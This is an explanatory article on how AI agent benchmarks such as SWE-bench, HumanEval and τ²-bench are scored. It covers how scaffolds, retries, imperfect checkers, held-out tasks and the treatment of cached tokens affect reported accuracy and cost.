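# Cost accounting and held-out tasks in benchmarks for AI agents

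## What agent leaderboards measure and who relies on them

A benchmark for AI agents is a fixed set of tasks with a method for scoring the results. Agents are AI systems that work through a job in many steps, such as repairing software or booking a flight. A leaderboard ranks systems by their scores. AI companies quote leaderboards in their advertising. Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, named the software-repair benchmark SWE-bench as one that AI labs love to list when they release a model, and welcomed new results that the labs had not reported themselves. Buyers read leaderboards too. NIST, the US standards agency, addressed its draft guidance on automated benchmarks to organisations that deploy AI as well as those that develop it, and expects evaluation reports to inform purchasing. Governments also run their own agent tests, partly to learn what malicious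 users could do with a new model.

All of these readers see the same number, usually a percentage. What it means is easiest to see from a single task.

### One task from prompt to score

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues built *SWE-bench* (2023) from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They collected about 90,000 proposed changes and kept those that a project had accepted, that resolved an "issue" (a user's bug report or feature request) and that altered the project's tests. They then ran the tests before and after each change and discarded changes that didn't turn at least one failing test into a passing one, which left 2,294 tasks.

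One task in the benchmark comes from requests, a library that Python programs use to fetch web pages. A user had complained that the library garbled the word GET, which asks a web server for a page. The server received b'GET' instead of GET and answered "404 Not Found". An agent attempting the task gets the user's complaint and the project's code from before the fix. Across the benchmark, the average complaint is 195 words long and the average codebase has 438,000 lines, so a good part of the work is finding the code to change.

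*SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) includes the full record of an attempt at this task by OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. A language model on its own only produces text. To act, it needs a scaffold, which consists of the prompts, tools and control code around it. The paper's scaffold, also named SWE-agent, instructed the model to write one thought and one command per turn, ran the command on a computer, and sent back the output with a request for the next command. The model and the scaffold together make up the agent. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines an agent the same way, using "harness" as another word for scaffold, so evaluating an agent means evaluating the model and scaffold working together.

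A run is one attempt by one agent at one task. This one took ten commands. The first found two files with the right name, and the model correctly identified one as a leftover from the build process. It opened the other, searched for the function the user had blamed, jumped to line 428 and added three lines that convert the word properly. It then wrote a short script to send the kind of request that used to fail, and the server returned "200", the code for success. The agent deleted the script and submitted its patch, the list of changed lines.

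That script served as a checker, meaning anything that shows the agent during a run whether its answer looks right. The grader runs only after the agent has stopped. SWE-bench's grader applies the patch and runs two groups of tests, which Epoch AI, a research group, describes as those that failed because of the bug and should now pass, and those that passed before and should still pass. A task counts as resolved only if every test passes. This patch passed them all. The project's own programmers had fixed the same line more neatly, using a conversion function already in the library, and Yang and colleagues note that the agent's version could make the code harder to maintain. The grader does not measure neatness or maintainability. A SWE-bench score is the percentage of tasks resolved, and in Yang and colleagues' main test the agent resolved 286 of 2,294, or 12.47%.

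How much of that belongs to the model? On a subset of 300 simpler tasks, Yang and colleagues kept GPT-4 Turbo and changed what surrounded it:

| Set-up around GPT-4 Turbo | Tasks resolved | Average cost per resolved task |
|---|---|---|
| Files from a keyword search, one answer, no further steps | 2.67% | $0.13 |
| Agent with a plain command line | 11.00% | $1.46 |
| Agent with the SWE-agent scaffold | 18.00% | $1.67 |

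The averages exclude money spent on failed runs. Even small settings affected the score. When the scaffold showed the model a whole file at once instead of 100 lines at a time, the score fell from 18% to 12.7%.

Scaffolds have multiplied since. Those listed in *SWE-MILE* (2026) include mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model only a command line, and Agentless, which replaces the open-ended loop with a fixed sequence of locating, repairing and validating. The choice of scaffold still affects scores. On the leaderboard in Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), which uses 500 SWE-bench tasks checked by human reviewers, Claude Opus 4.8 resolves 88.6% at $1.92 a task inside mini-SWE-agent and 85.8% at $0.67 a task inside Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding product. The benchmark's official site, SWE-bench, addresses this variation by offering both a full leaderboard open to any kind of system and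 a "bash only" one that puts every model in the same minimal scaffold.

### The critique in "AI Agents That Matter"

The case for giving agents their own benchmarking rules comes mostly from five researchers at Princeton University. Their paper, *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024), argued that agents differ so much from language models alone that testers should rethink how they benchmark agents. The group had published the finding about costs in a blog post two months earlier, according to its announcement of the paper, *New paper* (2024). The paper appeared in the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025. In 2020, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky's *Utility is in the Eye of the User* had already objected that language-model leaderboards favoured performance over compactness, fairness and energy efficiency. Agents made this problem considerably worse.

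The first is the amount of computing that a single answer can use. Language models process text in tokens, each a short word or a piece of one, and their makers charge by the token. In a single model call, the model reads a prompt, writes an answer and stops. An agent calls its model again at every step, and most scaffolds resend a record of the earlier steps each time, so the number of tokens grows quickly. Yang and colleagues stopped any run that passed $4 and submitted whatever edits existed by then. Kapoor and colleagues estimate that $4 bought hundreds of thousands of tokens. A token budget is the same kind of limit, set in tokens instead of dollars. By 2026, the top agent on Vals AI's table used 1.09 million tokens per task.

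Models also answer partly at random, so an agent that tries again may succeed where it failed before. Developers can therefore raise accuracy, to some extent, by spending more. The paper's first criticism is that ranking agents by accuracy alone rewards this spending, and a developer can reach the top with a costly agent that contains no new idea. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, Kapoor and colleagues found that plain retrying did about as well as the most elaborate published agents, for less money. They conclude that evaluators must control for cost even if they have no interest in cost itself, because otherwise they cannot tell whether a higher score comes from a better design or from more spending.

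The Princeton group reported in mid-2024 that charts of accuracy against cost were becoming more common. Yet Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* that agent evaluations still rarely report costs. In their own tests on Online Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark, one agent cost $171 to run and another $1,577, but their accuracy differed by two percentage points. Vals AI now shows cost, tokens and time beside each score but still ranks by score.

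The second reason is that a developer can program knowledge of the test directly into an agent's scaffold. This goes further than contamination, a long-standing worry in language model testing, in which test questions appear in a model's training data. Most agent benchmarks have only a few hundred tasks, so in principle a lookup table of answers would score 100% on many of them.

Some agents have knowledge of a benchmark's tasks built in, though nobody submits a lookup table. Kapoor and colleagues examined STeP, then the leading agent on WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on copies of websites such as Reddit and GitLab. STeP completed 35.8% of the tasks, more than ten percentage points ahead of the next agent. Its developers had written fixed procedures for the kinds of task that WebArena contains. To reach a user's profile on the Reddit copy, for example, STeP added "/user/" and the person's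 name to the web address, which works until the site changes its addresses. This design was reasonable for the STeP team's purpose, which was to build procedures for tasks known in advance, but the leaderboard would have badly misled someone looking for an agent to use on the open web. A scaffold can also include test knowledge by accident. The 2025 project discovered, after paying for its runs, that a scaffold in the official repository of the customer-service benchmark TAU-bench included actual test tasks among its worked examples.

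The second complaint is that many benchmarks lack adequate held-out tasks, which agent developers do not see until their agent is scored. Kapoor and colleagues surveyed 17 agent benchmarks and found that most had no suitable held-out set. They argue that benchmark developers should be responsible for preventing shortcuts, because designing one test without shortcuts is far easier than inspecting every agent for signs that it used them.

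The boundary between agents and other systems is blurry, though both complaints rely on a clear one. An agent is traditionally defined as anything that perceives its environment and acts on it, which includes even a thermostat. Kapoor and colleagues treat agency as a matter of degree. A system has more of it when it pursues complex goals with little supervision, and when the model, instead of a fixed program, decides what happens next. By that standard, Agentless has little agency and SWE-agent has more, but leaderboards rank both kinds of system together.

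### Three uses of one score

According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), NIST's draft guidance has evaluators choose their objectives in the first stage, before they run anything. This order is sensible because people want at least three different things from an agent score.

Researchers want to know which change made a system better, so they need to hold everything else constant. They need to use the same scaffold when comparing models, and the same model and similar spending when comparing scaffolds. Kapoor and colleagues advise against measuring cost in dollars when evaluating models, because prices fall over time and large companies can charge less for reasons unrelated to research. The amount of computing used is a more stable measure.

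A buyer, by contrast, needs to know today's price and the accuracy on work that resembles the buyer's own. Stand-ins for price can mislead buyers. Kapoor and colleagues point to the French company Mistral, which promoted a model with a chart of "active parameters", the share of a model's internal numbers that it uses for each token. The chart put an earlier Mistral model level with a rival, but in June 2024 one provider charged half as much for the rival.

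The third use, which the paper's division leaves out, is finding out how dangerous a model could be. This requires measuring the capability ceiling, the best that a model can do with an ample budget and a good scaffold. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, lists finding security holes in software as one skill that agent tests measure. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), a practical guide from the government evaluators in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, covers "capability elicitation", which means drawing out what a model can really do.

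Vals AI's table shows how researchers and buyers need different information from a leaderboard. In September 2026 Claude Opus 5 ranked first with 97.0% and the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro second with 96.4%, both in the same bare scaffold. For a researcher this is a fair comparison, and it suggests a tie, because the gap is three tasks out of 500 and chance could easily produce it. For a buyer the ranking is nearly useless without the cost per task, which is $1.29 for Claude Opus 5 and $0.10 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Over 10,000 similar repairs, Claude Opus 5 would cost about $11,900 more and, if the gap is real, complete 60 more of them. That is roughly $200 for each extra repair, which some buyers would pay.

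A leaderboard that reports cost can still mislead buyers if its test does not resemble how they will use the system. In NovelQA, a benchmark of questions about whole novels, the system gets all the questions about a novel at once. This suits research on how models handle long texts, but readers ask questions one at a time, and a system that takes in the whole novel must then process it again for each question. Kapoor and colleagues compared that method with one that retrieves only the relevant passages. The two were about equally accurate, but retrieval cost half as much under NovelQA's procedure and less than a twentieth as much when questions were asked one at a time.

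For someone worried about danger, the same two scores on Vals AI's table are minimum estimates of what the models can do. Vals AI chose its minimal scaffold for fairness and acknowledges that a better one may exist for any given model. It has also stopped running new models on the benchmark because scores have bunched near the top, where the test can no longer measure how much more a model could do.

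## Testing whether a high score comes from retries

Suppose an agent solves a task on 30% of its tries and can retry until a checker that is never wrong approves its answer. Each try fails with probability 0.7, so five independent tries all fail with probability 0.7^5, or about 17%, and the agent finds a right answer within five tries about 83% of the time. In general, if each try succeeds with probability p, at least one of k independent tries succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. A benchmark that counts the whole sequence as one run will give this agent the same score as an agent that succeeds 83% of the time on its first try.

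Retries rarely raise a score that much across a whole benchmark, because p differs from task to task. An agent that averages 30% may have a 30% chance on every task, or it may always solve three tasks in ten and never solve the other seven, in which case retrying gains nothing. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct up to 250 tries at each task in SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset of SWE-bench. One try solved 15.9% of the tasks. If the model had a 15.9% chance on every task, five tries would solve 58%. Five tries actually solved 29.6%, and 250 tries solved 56%.

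That was still well above 43%, the best single-try result at the time. Brown and colleagues found that on most of their benchmarks, each doubling of tries gave roughly the same gain, in some cases up to 10,000 tries. More tries don't help when p is zero. The Pythia models, a family of small open models, solved none of the programming problems in the CodeContests set in 10,000 tries each.

### Any try, the chosen answer, or every try

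After k tries at a task, an evaluator can report quite different numbers:

| Measure | Counts as success when | Value for p = 0.3, k = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Any-of-k (also "pass@k" or "coverage") | at least one try is right | 83% |
| Chosen answer | the one answer the agent submits is right | 30% if it picks blindly, 83% with a perfect checker |
| All-k (also "pass^k") | every try is right | 0.2% |

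Any-of-k can be much higher than the score for the chosen answers. Brown and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct answer 128 problems from MATH, a set of competition-style word problems. Increasing the number of tries from 100 to 10,000 raised any-of-k from 82.9% to 98.44%. They then picked one answer per problem without knowing the solution, either by majority vote (the most common answer) or with a second model trained to score answers. The largest improvement from the extra 9,900 tries was from 40.50% to 41.41%. Majority voting misses a right answer that turns up only once in a thousand tries, even though any-of-k counts it.

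All-k matters when an agent has to do the same job repeatedly and reliably. In *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, Yang and Shi (2026) tested Google's gemini-3-flash as an airline's customer-service agent in a benchmark called τ²-bench. It succeeded in 80.7% of conversations and got 74.0% of tasks right in all three attempts. If it had been equally likely to succeed on every task, it would have gotten only 53% right all three times. So most of its failures fall on the same tasks each time, which makes it more reliable on the other tasks but limits how much retries can raise its score.

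Brown and colleagues estimate any-of-k with a standard method that uses one pool of more than k tries, rather than many separate sequences of k tries. Suppose an agent makes ten tries at a task and three are right. There are 252 ways to draw five tries from the ten, and 21 of them contain no right answer, so the estimate for any-of-5 is 231/252, or 92%. Putting the observed 30% into the formula above would give 83%, but that shortcut gives estimates that are too low on average when the pool is small. The share of draws in which every try is right gives the estimate for all-k.

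### The HumanEval experiment

By early 2024, several papers had credited planning, reflection and debugging with raising scores on HumanEval. Kapoor and colleagues tested whether retrying alone would raise them as much. The models they used are long out of date, but the design is still a good template for testing whether a high score comes from retries.

HumanEval has 164 problems, each asking for one short Python function. Most problem descriptions include a few example tests, which an agent can run to check its code. The final grader uses separate tests. Kapoor and colleagues ran three published agents on a version of the benchmark that has example tests for every problem. All three agents write code, run it against tests and respond to failures. LDB debugs the code, LATS explores alternative solutions, and Reflexion has the model write down what went wrong before it tries again. The study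 left out AgentCoder, the agent at the top of the leaderboard, because its code was not public.

The paper compared these with three very simple agents. "Retry" called GPT-4 up to five times and submitted the first answer that passed the example tests. It kept the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is, at zero, which still leaves a little variation. "Warming" did the same but raised the temperature to 0.3 for the second and third tries and 0.5 for the last two. "Escalation" started with a cheap model, Llama-3 8B, and moved to GPT-3.5, Llama-3 70B and finally GPT-4 as each one failed. Every agent ran on the full benchmark five times.

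| Agent | Mean accuracy (lowest to highest) | Mean cost for 164 problems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, one try | 73.9% (72.0–76.2) | $0.05 |
| GPT-4, one try | 89.6% (87.8–90.9) | $1.93 |
| Escalation | 85.0% (84.1–85.4) | $0.27 |
| Retry, GPT-4 | 92.0% (91.4–92.7) | $2.51 |
| Warming, GPT-4 | 93.2% (92.1–93.9) | $2.45 |
| Reflexion, GPT-4 | 87.8% (86.0–90.9) | $3.90 |
| LDB, GPT-3.5 | 80.2% (78.7–82.9) | $0.63 |
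| LDB, GPT-4 writes, GPT-3.5 debugs | 91.0% (89.0–92.1) | $2.19 |
| LDB, GPT-4 | 93.3% (92.1–94.5) | $6.36 |
| LDB, Reflexion writes, GPT-3.5 debugs | 88.9% (86.6–91.5) | $4.19 |
| LDB, Reflexion writes, GPT-4 debugs | 92.9% (91.5–95.1) | $7.26 |
| LATS, GPT-3.5 | 80.4% (78.7–83.5) | $9.49 |
| LATS, GPT-4 | 88.0% (82.3–91.5) | $134.50 |

Warming tied with the best version of LDB at well under half the cost. LATS cost 55 times as much as warming and scored lower. Reflexion and LATS didn't beat a single try by plain GPT-4, though the ranges overlap. Among the elaborate agents, LDB was competitive when GPT-4 wrote the code and GPT-3.5 debugged it. That version cost slightly less than retrying GPT-4 and was only slightly less accurate. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no earlier paper that had compared its agent with any of the three simple ones on HumanEval.

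Newer models might have seen HumanEval's answers in training, so *AI Agents That Matter* repeated the test with the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Warming scored 90.6% for $3.88, Reflexion 80.2% for $8.29 and LATS 83.5% for $360.02.

These results remove most of the evidence that planning and reflection had raised HumanEval scores, but they don't prove that the techniques are useless. GPT-4 alone missed only about 17 problems, and warming solved about six of those, which left little room for a better technique to raise the score. Reflexion and LATS also have the model write its own tests, and bad tests may have led them to discard correct code. Kapoor and colleagues leave open whether such techniques help on harder tasks such as SWE-bench. Scaffold design does matter there, since SWE-agent outperformed a plain command line. But its advantage came largely from better commands for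 viewing and editing files, so it is weak evidence that reflection would help.

### When the checker passes wrong answers

Checkers are rarely perfect, and example tests miss many bugs. One HumanEval problem asks for a function that returns only the positive numbers in a list. The model CodeGen-6B wrote one that also rounded every number down to a whole number, and it passed because the tests contained only whole numbers.

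Let f be the share of wrong answers that the checker passes. On each try, the agent produces a right answer with probability p, or a wrong answer that passes with probability (1 − p)f. Anything else sends it back for another try. With unlimited tries the agent eventually submits something, and the chance that it is right is

p / (p + (1 − p)f).

For p = 0.3 and f = 0.1, unlimited retries reach at most 81%. For p = 0.1 and the same f, the ceiling is 53%, because a weaker agent submits more wrong answers that the checker could accept. The formula assumes that the checker accepts every right answer. If it rejects some, the ceiling is lower.

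Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured this problem in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, first known as "Inference Scaling fLaws". They used HumanEval+ and MBPP+, two sets of programming problems that add many extra tests to older benchmarks. They accepted an answer if it passed the original tests and counted it as correct if it passed the full set. They collected at least 200 answers per problem from each model on HumanEval+ and 50 on MBPP+. Accepted answers from weaker models were wrong more often. For several models, the share of accepted answers that were correct was lower than GPT-4o's accuracy on a single try, so no number of retries would let those models match it.

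The best number of tries is often small, and the measurements for one model, Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval, help explain why. The model had an 87% chance of answering correctly per try on 58% of the problems, and a 13% chance on the rest. The tests rejected 75% of wrong answers, so f was 0.25. The first try is therefore right 56% of the time and is a wrong answer that passes 11% of the time. A failed try strongly suggests that the problem is hard. The chance that it's an easy one falls from 58% to 17% after one failure and to 3% after two. From the third try on, an answer that passes is more likely wrong than right. Unlimited retries would produce 72% right submissions and 28% wrong ones, which is 16 points more right answers and 17 points more wrong ones than stopping after one try.

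Whether more tries are worthwhile depends on how harmful a mistake is. Stroebl and colleagues tested penalties for a wrong answer ranging from zero to eight times the value of a right one. At four times, the best number of tries was five or fewer for all four Llama and Code Llama models they plotted, even though they treated computing as free. At high enough penalties, the best number was zero, so a user would do better not to ask the model at all. For the Code Llama and Command models, the error rate rose slowly with more tries, so many more tries were worthwhile at low penalties. Stroebl and colleagues couldn't find an intuitive reason for this difference between models.

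An evaluator who uses the same tests as checker and grader will see none of this, because every answer that passes counts as right. The 56% on SWE-bench Lite has this weakness, because Brown and colleagues counted a task as solved if any of the 250 patches passed the benchmark's own tests. Those tests came with the fix, so a programmer facing a new bug doesn't have them yet. The figure fairly measures how often at least one of 250 patches passes, which is a poor guide to what an agent would achieve in use. For 11.3% of the tasks, the tests also gave different results on different runs of the same patch, so each retry is another chance for a wrong patch to pass by luck.

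Proof checkers are the main exception. Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check, accepts only valid proofs, so f is zero and the ceiling is 100% for any problem the model has some chance of proving.

More tries can lower the score when a ranking method chooses among several answers. In *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), which re-evaluated techniques for improving AI-written code, one model's score on a test of how fast the code runs fell from 80.8 to 73.7 as the number of candidate answers rose beyond four.

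### Elaborate scaffolds at equal budgets

The HumanEval experiment covered three agents on one easy benchmark. Later studies have repeated the comparison more widely and with tighter control of spending, mostly with the same result.

The cleanest design is in Mirzaei's *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026). Mirzaei took 150 questions from each of two mathematics benchmarks and drew 16 answers to each question from a small open model, then used majority votes over subsets of those answers to plot accuracy against tokens used. The paper compared each rival method, including Reflexion and debates between copies of the model, with voting at the number of tokens that method had used. In 36 comparisons, no rival method was reliably better than voting. Ten comparisons found the rival reliably worse, and the other 26 showed no reliable difference.

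To isolate the cause, Mirzaei held a set of eight answers fixed and either asked the model to pick the best or took the most common one. Taking the most common answer won by 5 to 17 points for models of 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, and by a statistically negligible 1 to 2 points at 7 billion. But methods that made the model revise its own work still lost by 4 to 10 points at 7 billion. Under Reflexion, the smallest model judged its own first answer correct on every question, so it never reflected, and nobody could have told this from its score.

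These models are tiny by current standards and worked without tools, and the test could reliably detect only differences of about five points or more. This is not enough to conclude that a frontier model gains nothing from checking its work.

The same question applies to systems built from several cooperating agents, since they nearly always use more tokens than one agent does. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, compared a single agent with five multi-agent designs on questions that require combining several facts. With equal limits on reasoning tokens, the single agent was best or tied for best at every budget except the smallest, 100 tokens, which was too little for useful reasoning. They attribute this to the messages agents pass each other, which can't contain more information about the answer than the full material they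 came from. This argument assumes that the single agent makes perfect use of the material it is given. It may not when the material is long or cluttered, and dividing the work could then help.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) is more favourable to teams. As Yang and Shi summarise it, the study covered 260 configurations and produced a rule of thumb that extra agents help when a single agent scores below about 45% and hurt when it scores above. The rule correctly predicted the direction of the effect in 15 of 16 later checks, although the statistical relationship behind it failed a stricter test. Yang and Shi tried the rule on τ²-bench, with one agent talking to the customer, another handling the database and a third advising on policy. Under a shared token budget, the team scored 28 points lower on average than a single agent. Without a limit, it at best matched the single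 agent, using 5.5 times as many tokens. However, the agent giving the orders never saw the descriptions of the database tools, and the database agent carried out only about a quarter of its orders for changes exactly as written. These are serious flaws, so the result reflects the design of this team as much as it reflects teams in general.

*PACE* (2026) pools 516 multi-agent configurations from nine studies and finds that they score an average of 2.6 points below their study's reference baseline. One study supplies 180 of the configurations and has the worst average. Among the comparisons with stronger baselines, only one study has a positive average, of 2 points, and it did not match compute between its multi-agent systems and the baseline.

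*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compares code evolution systems with two simple methods. In code evolution, a language model improves a program over many generations, and some of these systems have thousands of lines of code. Random sampling means generating many programs independently and keeping the best. Sequential sampling means showing the model a random selection of its earlier working programs and asking for more.

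On nine mathematical problems, with a budget of $20 each, random sampling matched or beat the system ShinkaEvolve on four, and sequential sampling did so on six. On ten hard optimisation tasks, both simple methods beat it on eight. But in ten machine-learning competitions with a 24-hour limit, random sampling matched or beat the specialist system AIDE on only two, while sequential sampling did so on six. Independent retries are therefore too weak a baseline for some work. An agent that can see how its earlier programs performed has information that a fresh try lacks, whereas a model gains no such information by rereading its own answer. That difference explains most of the pattern in these studies, though no one has tested it directly across all of them.

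### Is retrying cheating?

A programmer with a good test suite has no reason to care how many drafts the agent discarded. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, treats picking the best of several tries as one of the ways to get the best performance from a model. It also describes a measure that suits this view, the cost of one try divided by its chance of success. This is the expected cost of a right answer when tries are independent and the user can recognise success. By this measure, a $0.10 try that works 20% of the time is better than a $1 try that works 80% of the time, because the expected cost of a right answer is $0.50 rather than $1.25.

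This is a good objection to banning retries, and the HumanEval experiment doesn't contradict it. Warming is a perfectly good agent, but it is a mistake to credit a score to reflection when retrying would have produced it too. A published score that relies on retries is fair if users will have the same checker that the agent had in the test. HumanEval's example tests qualify because they come with the problem, but SWE-bench's grading tests don't qualify.

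Some jobs allow no retries. A customer-service agent that cancels the wrong ticket can't undo the mistake, and Yang and Shi cite an analysis of airline and retail tasks in which each wrong action of this kind cut the odds of success by more than 90%. For such jobs, the single-try and all-k scores are relevant, and the any-of-k score is nearly meaningless.

An evaluator cannot treat five short runs as equivalent to one run with five times the budget. METR points out that an agent expecting to work for a week may approach the job differently from one expecting to work for a day.

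### Baselines to run

An evaluator testing a new agent should run these alongside it, with the same underlying model and the same total budget unless noted:

- One try by the model in a minimal scaffold, at whatever it costs. Without this there is no way to tell what the rest of the agent adds.
- Retries using the agent's own checker, stopping at the first answer that passes. Raising the temperature after each failure takes one extra line of code and did slightly better on HumanEval.
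- A majority vote, if there is no checker and answers are short enough to compare.
- Escalation from cheap models to expensive ones. This changes the model on purpose, so it tests value for money and says nothing about the scaffold.
- Sequential tries that show the model its earlier attempts and their results, for tasks that reward gradual improvement.
- For a multi-agent system, a single agent with the whole team's budget.

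Each baseline needs the same hints as the agent under test, because hints can affect the score. Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve on one geometry problem three times with its usual prompt, which contains expert advice, and three times with a plain prompt. All three runs with the usual prompt reached the best result ShinkaEvolve's developers had reported, but only one run with the plain prompt did.

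The evaluator should also estimate f by grading a sample of passing answers with stricter tests than the checker's, and should log how often each part of the agent is used. In Mirzaei's study, such a log would have shown immediately that Reflexion's reflection step was never used.

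## Counting what a run costs

Comparing an agent with a simple baseline at the same budget requires calculating what each one costs. Two evaluators can calculate costs for the same run that differ severalfold, mostly because they treat repeated text differently.

Most scaffolds resend the record of earlier steps with every call. A run of 20 steps that adds 10,000 tokens to the record each time sends 200,000 new tokens and resends 1.9 million old ones. Providers avoid reprocessing some of the old tokens through prompt caching, which stores the results computed for the start of a prompt and reuses them when the next prompt starts with the same text. They often charge about a tenth of the usual price for cached text.

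### The ledger of one run

*System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) gives the cost of one model call as

C = p_r R + p_w W + p_u U + p_o O.

For each call, R is the number of tokens the provider has already stored (cache reads), W is the number of new tokens it stores for later calls (cache writes), U is the number of new tokens it doesn't store, and O is the number of output tokens. Each p is the price per token of that kind. The sum over all calls is the run's model bill.

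*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) lists Claude Opus 4.7's prices per million tokens as $5 for ordinary input, $25 for output and $0.50 for cache reads. Storing text in the cache costs $6.25 for five minutes or $10 for an hour. Five-minute storage saves money if the model rereads the text at least once, and hour-long storage does if the model rereads it at least twice.

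Providers bill reasoning tokens, which a model writes while working out its answer, as output even if the user never sees them. *MExAS* (2026), a benchmark of exhaustive searches through document collections, also counts them as output and includes calls by sub-agents, the helpers that a main agent starts. Some scaffolds call a model to summarise the record when it gets long, and *Beyond Token Savings* (2026), a study of such shortening, adds those calls to the total. Shortening can also make the remaining text more expensive, because caching works only up to the first change in the prompt. If a scaffold deletes an early message, everything after it is billed as new input at full price.

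Tools and computing can cost as much as the model. *Analytic next-to-leading-order helicity cross sections for vector-boson production at finite transverse momentum* (2026) describes a two-month physics calculation done with AI agents. Checking the results took 410,000 hours of processor time, worth $6,000 to $20,000 at cloud prices, comparable to the project's whole model bill.

In many customer-service benchmarks, a second model plays the customer and a third grades the replies. The evaluator pays for both, but neither is part of the agent. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026), a set of 555 customer-management tasks, leaves them out of each agent's cost. If an agent consults a checker model to decide whether to try again, the checker should count towards the agent's cost, because the agent will need it in real use too.

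Failed runs belong in the total because users pay for them too, and leaving them out can greatly understate the cost of a success. In Yang and colleagues' test on 300 tasks, the SWE-agent scaffold resolved 54, at an average of $1.67 per successful run. The other 246 runs could each have cost up to about $4, so the cost per success, meaning all spending divided by the number of successes, could be anywhere from $1.67 to about $20. Even Kapoor and colleagues left out the cost of one failed run when they repeated the HumanEval experiment with older models. The LATS agent with GPT-3.5 was still working on one problem after five hours, so they marked the problem wrong and excluded the run's cost.

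Provider outages need to be treated separately from model failures. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of bookkeeping work, gives a model that exhausts its token budget one more turn to answer. It scores the run as zero if the model still submits nothing, but drops a run that ends because of a provider error. Dropping the run is fair to the model, though someone using the agent would still pay for the wasted calls.

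The last item is tuning, which a developer pays for once. Kapoor and colleagues tuned an agent that finds Wikipedia passages for multi-step questions, searching for prompts that were accurate and short. With GPT-3.5, the search cost $2.71, against $0.03 for a standard tuning method. The resulting agent cost $0.17 per 100 questions, against $0.38 for the standard one, at similar accuracy, so the extra spending pays for itself after about 1,300 questions. On the 200 questions in their test, their agent costs $3.06 with tuning included and the standard one $0.80. Excluding tuning costs, the figures are $0.35 and $0.77. *Better, Faster, Stronger* (2026), which studies agents that learn reusable skills, divides the cost of learning among the runs in the same batch. If a business used the skills for months, each run's share would be much smaller.

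Which items to include depends on the use of the score:

| Item | Comparing two designs | Buying an agent | Testing for danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model calls, including sub-agents, summaries and checkers | Include | Include | Include |
| Tools and computing | Include if the designs use them differently | Include | Include |
| Simulated user and final grader | Leave out | Leave out | Leave out |
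| Failed runs | Include | Include | Include |
| Runs lost to outages | Leave out and rerun | List separately | Leave out and rerun |
| One-time tuning | List separately | Divide by the expected number of tasks | Include in full |

A test of dangerous capabilities should count the full cost of tuning the agent, rather than spread it over many uses, because an attacker might need the agent to succeed only once. A benchmark's grader checks the agent's work for free, so a buyer who has to check that work should add the cost of doing so.

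### One run, several totals

*HPCAgent-Bench* (Budanaz, Paleari and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for agents that make scientific code run faster, expresses rival ways of counting tokens as a single weighted sum. It uses three sets of weights, called effective, billed and total, and cites another paper that weights cached input, new input and output at 1:2:12. Under that ratio, a run with 2 million tokens of cached input, 200,000 of new input and 50,000 of output counts the same as 3 million tokens of cached input.

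| Convention | Weights for new input, cached input, output | Example run |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | 1, 0, 1 | 0.25 million |
| Billed | 1, 0.1, 1 | 0.45 million |
| 1:2:12, rescaled so that new input counts as 1 | 1, 0.5, 6 | 1.5 million |
| Total | 1, 1, 1 | 2.25 million |

The effective count measures how much distinct text the agent handled, and the total count measures how much text passed through the model. The billed count is meant to be closest to an invoice, but it gives output the same weight as new input, and providers charge several times more for output. At $1.25 per million tokens of input and $10 per million of output, with cached input at a tenth of the input price, the example run costs $1.00. New input costs 25 cents, cached input 25 cents, and output 50 cents, though output is only a ninth of the billed count. With no cache discount, the run costs $3.25.

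The discount for cached input varies between models. In the prices that *Better, Faster, Stronger* uses, cached input costs a tenth of the ordinary rate for OpenAI's gpt-5.4-mini and a quarter for Google's gemini-3-flash-preview.

These choices affect published comparisons. Budanaz and colleagues ran the small model Qwen3.8-27B in two scaffolds, OpenHands and Claude Code. OpenHands used 4% more tokens than Claude Code by the effective count, a statistically negligible difference, but less than half as many by the total count. The results differ because extra turns resend old text, which the effective count ignores and the total count includes in full. In their experiments, the choice of weights alone changed a cost ratio by a factor of up to 2.4, enough to change which of two agents looks cheaper.

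Raw token totals can be a misleading measure of cost, even for a single model. Ren, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Coordination Mode as the First-Class Citizen*, had teams of agents build web applications. On a messaging app, Claude Opus 4.8 used 114 million tokens and cost $654 when each agent owned one feature, but used 140 million tokens and cost $118 when the team planned its tests first. The prices per token were the same, so the second team's tokens must have been mostly cached ones, which are cheaper.

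Banerjee and colleagues avoid the issue with a cache-neutral rule, which charges every input token at the ordinary input rate, cached or not, and every output token at the output rate. Anyone can repeat the calculation from the total input and output tokens, and an agent doesn't look cheaper because the provider cached its text. But the rule overstates the cost of long runs, where most input is repeated from earlier in the run. In *NatureBench* (2026), a set of 90 scientific tasks taken from papers in Nature journals, Claude Opus 4.7 used an average of 24.25 million input tokens and 179,300 output tokens per run. The reported average cost, with cache discounts, is $21.65. At the list prices above, it would be about $126 under the cache-neutral rule.

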